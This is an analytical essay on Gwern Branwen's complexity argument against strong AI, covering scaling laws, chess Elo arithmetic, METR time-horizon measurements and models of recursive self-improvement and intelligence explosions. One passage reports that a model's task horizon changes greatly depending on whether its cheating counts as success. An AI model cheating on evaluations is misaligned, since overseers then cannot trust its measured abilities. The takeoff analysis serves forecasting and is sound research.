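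The two teams also disagreed about how to spend a compute budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of an increase into model size. This advice led to very large models such as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing parameters and data in equal proportion. By their formula, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher should have had about 40 billion parameters for the same compute. Dividing the budget this way is a constant-factor gain of the sort Branwen had in mind, because a lab gets a better model from the same number of operations.

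Both the million and the 90 are approximate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula closely matches the data it was fitted to but becomes less accurate the further it is extrapolated to larger amounts of compute.

Either way, the returns diminished steeply. Under the square or cube growth that Naam suggested, a mind with twice the intelligence would be 4 or 8 times as hard to build. If halving the loss counts as doubling intelligence, doubling it took either 90 times or a million times as much computing power. On this measure, the complexity argument was right about diminishing returns and Naam's milder examples were too optimistic, but the models' abilities still kept growing.

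GPT-3, for example, used about 160 times the training compute of its predecessor GPT-2, which should lower the loss by about 22% on the Kaplan exponent. Yet GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen's 2020 essay on GPT-3, says that it halved GPT-2's loss, but he seems to have mixed up units. His figure of 3.3 for GPT-2 is in bits, whereas the formula that gives 1.73 for GPT-3 uses natural logarithms. In natural-log units GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the drop is about a quarter. The correction helps Branwen's case, because a smaller gain in prediction brought the same new abilities.

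Branwen also explains why small improvements in loss can matter much more than they appear to. Early in training, a model makes big gains by learning which letters are common and how to spell. Later gains come from skills such as choosing "she" over "he" for a character called Janelle. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun, but always getting it right lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether a character is alive or dead lowers it even less. The loss is an average over all text, most of which is easy to predict, so doing better on the passages that need reasoning barely changes it.

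That explains why ability could grow while the loss curve flattened, but it doesn't predict which abilities will appear at which loss. Branwen calculated that a GPT-4 with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would have a loss of about 1.24, but he said he didn't know what such a model would have learned.

### Whether scaling still pays

The recent evidence on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is mixed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but assessors didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked efficiency improvements made by other labs, which had used a lot of compute on experiments to find better training recipes before starting a big run. So extra compute doesn't guarantee the best model. But because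 the recipes differed, we can't tell from this comparison what a larger run would do with the same recipe.

Meanwhile, labs found another way to use compute by training reasoning models, which write at length before answering. Labs train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, often with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

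Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of that, because model sizes and training recipes were changing too. A forum commenter in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that labs didn't release models notably larger than GPT-4, with all the current techniques, until late 2025. The commenter guesses that these were Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, sized for 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute and trained with about as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. If so, the apparent plateau before then is weak evidence about larger models. But this is an outsider's inference, since the companies keep the models' sizes secret.

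The index has risen in a straight line while compute has multiplied every year, so each equal gain has required several times as much compute as the last. Scaling still works in the sense that more compute continues to produce better models. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the value of each gain, which a loss curve doesn't measure.

### Whether the essay foresaw scaling

A reader today could easily take the passage in Branwen's essay about "thousands or millions of times" more computing as a forecast, though nobody seems to have called it one in print. Branwen's reputation makes that reading more likely. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviewed him in 2024, introduced him as one of the first people to see the scaling of language models coming.

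There are three different claims here:

1. Complexity theory doesn't rule out strong AI.
2. More computing power can offset steeply rising costs.
3. Scaling up neural networks will produce general ability.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* makes the first two claims. The third, the scaling hypothesis, doesn't follow from them, since one could accept both and still think that AI needs a brilliant new algorithm that nobody will find for a century. The essay mentions neural networks mainly as an example of something hard to train and when discussing particular programs such as AlphaGo. It doesn't identify them as what to run on a million times more hardware.

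The example of Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes in support of his reply to step 3, shows that someone could accept the first claim and still not foresee what happened. In 2009 Aaronson said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI*, a blog post from December 2023, he writes that even with hindsight he knows of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened. He also recalls wondering in 2014 why nobody was training a chatbot on all the text on the Internet, and assuming that the experts had a good reason.

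Branwen's essay still had some value because it removed a bad argument against scaling. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Misha Belkin recalls that learning theory, as people understood it in 2010, suggested that such progress should be impossible with any method in the foreseeable future. The essay would have given its readers some protection against that mistake.

Branwen comes closest to the third claim in a passage about animals. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a human has 86 billion, or 113 times as many. He thinks each added neuron probably brought less benefit than the last, yet humans took over the planet. Language models later followed a similar pattern, with falling returns per unit and large effects overall. But evolution had already produced a design that worked when made larger. In the 2010s it was an open question whether anyone had such a design for machines, and the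 passage doesn't address it.

The second claim also doesn't specify how much computing power would be enough. Some algorithms solve every problem in theory but have constant factors so large that they would need a computer bigger than the universe. In 2020 Branwen wrote that he had long suspected training on text might be similarly impractical, requiring more text than exists or models 100 orders of magnitude larger. Complexity theory could not have ruled that out, so people had to train models of different sizes and measure the exponent.

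Branwen's account of how his view changed also counts against reading the essay as a forecast of scaling. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he says that in the mid-2000s he read Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who argued that the right algorithms would turn up once there was enough computing power. He was "super skeptical" and thought that algorithms needed deep mathematical insight. The success of neural networks at recognising images in 2012 made him wonder, and over the following years he kept noticing that models and datasets were getting bigger and more useful. He describes the change as gradual, with no single moment of discovery. GPT-2 shook him in 2019, but he calls GPT-3 "the crucial test", because if scaling were bogus, such a large increase in size should have produced nothing impressive.

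This is a recollection from years later, but it is believable because he admits a mistake and it matches what he wrote at the time. In the 2020 essay he says he had expected the curves to start bending by about 100 billion parameters, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, surprised him. He writes of the people who had believed in scaling all along, "I was wrong and they were right." So around 2014 to 2016, when he was writing about complexity, he was at most half persuaded of the third claim.

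Gwern deserves credit for recognising in 2020 what GPT-3 meant, when many researchers were calling it a disappointment. He argued that models could affordably grow another 100 to 1,000 times. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, and Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much. But he also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, and companies did eventually join one.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen reports that "the curves have not bent" and suggests mathematics as a possible surprise, since automated theorem proving might be near a sudden jump. That suggestion looks good after the proofs of autumn 2026. He also predicted there that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and he has since marked that prediction as his most important wrong one.

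## Whether small advantages stay small

Suppose the best agent solves only slightly larger problems than the others. According to steps 4 and 5 of the complexity argument, it then earns slightly greater rewards, which have small consequences in the long run. According to step 7, even many such agents together have small consequences. Complexity theory has no theorems about rewards, so these steps depend on evidence about markets, contests and research.

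Branwen replies to step 4 that the prize in a competition often depends on who comes first, whatever the margin. That is true of horse races and of markets that one company can dominate. Much other work isn't like that. For example, a nurse who works 2% faster treats about 2% more patients. And when the prize is fixed, the contest mostly decides who gets it. So the reply works best for contests whose outcome matters to everyone else, such as wars.

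Branwen also writes that an investing edge of 1% a year is worth a billionaire's fortune. That depends on how much money the investor manages. Someone who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has about 59% more money after 50 years, which won't make an ordinary saver a billionaire. But a fund manager with $100 billion of other people's money could use the same edge to earn an extra $1 billion a year.

### The chess example

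For step 5, Branwen imagines a match between Magnus Carlsen, whose chess rating peaked at 2882, and Komodo, a program rated 3358 in 2016. The Elo rating system converts the gap of 476 points into an expected score for Komodo:

1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94

Branwen's page leaves the "1 +" out of the formula, which would make the score 15.5 when the maximum is 1, but his answer of 0.94 is correct. If Komodo wins each game with probability 0.94 and there are no draws, it has about a 0.2% chance of losing three games in a best-of-five match, so it wins about 99.8% of matches.

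Branwen treats 0.94 as the share of games that Komodo wins, but an expected score counts a draw as half a win. Komodo could also score 0.94 by winning 88% of its games and drawing 12%. It would then fail to win the match only if it drew all five games, a chance of about 1 in 40,000, so draws help Branwen's case. The rating gap is approximate, because programs get their ratings mostly by playing other programs.

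A bigger problem is that scoring 94% is a large advantage. A player who wins 55% of games, with no draws, wins a best-of-five match only 59% of the time, and needs a match of about 1,000 games to be 99.9% sure of winning. Small advantages do add up, but that can take many repetitions. Repetition in a chess match also only averages out luck, since Komodo doesn't get stronger by winning the first game, whereas a company can reinvest its winnings, so its advantage can compound.

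### Long tasks

A long task has a similar structure if one mistake can ruin it. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and can't repair mistakes. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, it has about even odds of completing 69 steps. Raising reliability by less than one percentage point, to 99.9%, gives it the same odds of completing 693 steps, ten times as many.

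*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that slow progress on short tasks can hide fast progress on long ones. It tests this claim with a deliberately easy task that requires no outside knowledge or planning. The model gets a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

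Nearly all the models got the first step right. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was getting the total right less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could also do each individual step.

But the errors were not independent. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into a model's record of earlier turns, the model made more mistakes later. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not. A separate test gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have been about 99.99% reliable per step and Gemini about 99.8%, so a small difference in reliability would account for a list 18 times as long.

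A short computer program could do this job perfectly. Sinha and colleagues say that doing it well is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. In real tasks, an agent can also often notice and fix its mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures more realistic work. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours.

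METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

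The horizons are much less certain than the trend. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

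A tenfold increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive and the later part more impressive, since the horizon kept growing after the easy stretch.

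The simple formula doesn't fully explain this growth. If every step had the same independent chance of failure, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's figures for public models in early 2026 as about 12 hours and 1.5 hours, a ratio of 8. One reason is that models fail consistently at some tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So models probably need new skills as well as fewer occasional mistakes to do longer tasks.

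Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check. The November update added some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the evidence against step 5 is strong for well-specified computer work and weak for work that depends on judgment.

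### Naam's shrinking gains

Compounding advantages would matter most in AI research, because a better AI could help build the next one. Naam argued that the gains would shrink. In the original version of his post, he assumed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design an AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

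Branwen replied that this makes no sense, because the AI could copy itself with almost no effort, and the copy would be 100% as intelligent. The 70% probably comes from taking the square root of 2, which is 1.41, or about 70% of 2. That calculation assumes that a team of intelligence 1 can design only an AI of intelligence 1, but Naam had just supposed that it built one of intelligence 2.

Naam later changed the numbers. In the updated post, the first AI designs one that is 40% more intelligent than itself, which designs one that is 19% more intelligent again, and so on until intelligence has doubled overall. The rule behind this seems to be the one in the chart from his second post, where an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. An AI of intelligence 2 has a difficulty of 2² = 4, so the team can handle a difficulty of 4. An AI of intelligence I can handle I times as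 much:

I(next)² = 4 × I, so I(next) = 2√I

Starting from 2, this gives 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on. The first two gains, 41% and 19%, match Naam's figures. The sequence approaches 4, double the first AI's intelligence, because 2√4 = 4.

If difficulty grows as I^k instead, the rule becomes I(next) = 2 × I^(1/k), and the ceiling is 2^(k/(k−1)):

| Difficulty exponent k | Ceiling, with the original team as 1 |
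|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 2,048 |

In this model, Naam was right to rule out a takeoff for any k above 1, if a takeoff means unlimited growth. But at k = 1.1, the improvements stop at an AI with 2,048 times the ability of the whole team that built the first one. Even at k = 2, the final AI has four times that team's ability. Branwen's better reply to Naam was that I. J. Good and Vinge, who popularised the idea of an intelligence explosion, never needed growth to be endless, because what matters is how far above humans it stops.

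The ceiling also depends on the fixed resources that Branwen objected to. Suppose k = 2, but the first AI gets twice the original resources, the next gets four times, and so on. Intelligence then goes from 2 to 4 to 8 and keeps doubling. Under Naam's rule, each AI also starts its research from scratch. If it could build on all the earlier research, the sequence at k = 2 would be about 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and so on, with no ceiling even at constant resources. The labs have increased their computing power every year and they keep their research, so Naam's ceiling has little relevance to them.

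### Whether AI research could run away

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace guesses about difficulty with data. They use r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. In Naam's terms r is roughly 1/k, so his square law corresponds to an r of 0.5. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last when r is above 1, while progress continues but each doubling takes longer when r is below 1.

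Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that image recognition needed only 1/18 as much computing power to run in 2017 as in 2012 for the same results, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. They compare trends like this with the growth in the number of researchers and conclude that r is probably above 1. But researchers also got much more computing power for experiments over those years, so crediting all the progress to extra people overestimates r. Eth and Davidson consider limited computing power and long training runs the two main obstacles, and think there are plausible ways around both.

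The philosopher Toby Ord identifies a further obstacle in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research group Forethought in August 2026. He notes that earlier models mostly treat improvement as continuous, and in those models growth faster than exponential usually reaches infinity by a definite date. In practice, developers have to build and test each system before it can help with the next. If each round takes at least a day, for example, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date, so AI can't reach infinity by then, however much each round achieves.

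For a true runaway, the rounds of improvement have to keep getting shorter, toward zero. Ord gives an example from 1985 in which AI researchers double their own speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, so that their speed becomes infinite after four years. He thinks real rounds will hit a minimum length, because developing a new way of making chips can take decades and pretraining takes months. Hertling made a similar point against fast takeoff in 2014, calculating that an AI testing 1,000 ideas one after another, at 12 hours each, would need 1.4 years for a single round.

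Ord doesn't find this very reassuring. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, and even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year. His result weakens the case for a mathematical runaway but gives little support to step 5.

Some direct evidence now comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other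 labs' models, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

This is evidence that AI already speeds up its own development, but outsiders can't fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That condition is uncertain, and Ord's analysis shows why one year of acceleration can't settle it. Whether growth runs away depends on how returns and the length of each round change later, which nobody has measured.

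### Copies

Step 7 is the weakest step, because software is so easy to copy. Training a human Go champion takes many years, but anyone with the program and a suitable computer can run another AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. Hertling guessed that there were at most a few thousand very strong human chess players, compared with millions of computers able to run the best chess program. Easy copying also weakens Naam's point that the first human-level AI would be no match for the tens of thousands of people who built it, since there needn't be only one. However, copies need hardware and tend to make the same mistakes. A thousand copies working on one research problem will also duplicate much of each other's work, so they won't make a thousand times the progress. But step 7 holds only if nearly all of their extra work is worthless.

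### Evidence for modest effects

If small advantages grow so readily, we might expect large effects on companies by now. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. That counts against claims that AI is already transforming most businesses. It is weaker evidence about AI's total effect, because it doesn't measure the size of the effects and competition can pass the gains on to customers. If every shipping company uses the same route planner, prices may fall while profits stay the same.

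Epoch AI tested models on its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. Measured against the employee standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. This suggests another reason for the flat profits. If a report meets 82% of the standard, someone still has to find and fix the rest, which can take up much of the time saved. Rewards that depend on passing a threshold can therefore stay small for a long time and then rise quickly, so we can't infer from these results what slightly better models would be worth.

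In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more lasting reason to expect modest effects. They argue that some tasks leave little room to improve on human skill. Chess left a lot of room, but they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting may well have such a ceiling, for much the same reason that chaotic systems are hard to predict. Even then, an AI that only matched the best forecasters' accuracy could answer far more questions than they can.

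The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against the donor's interests, so the exact prediction could still be right. But there was clearly more room to improve on skilled human persuaders than the general argument would suggest.
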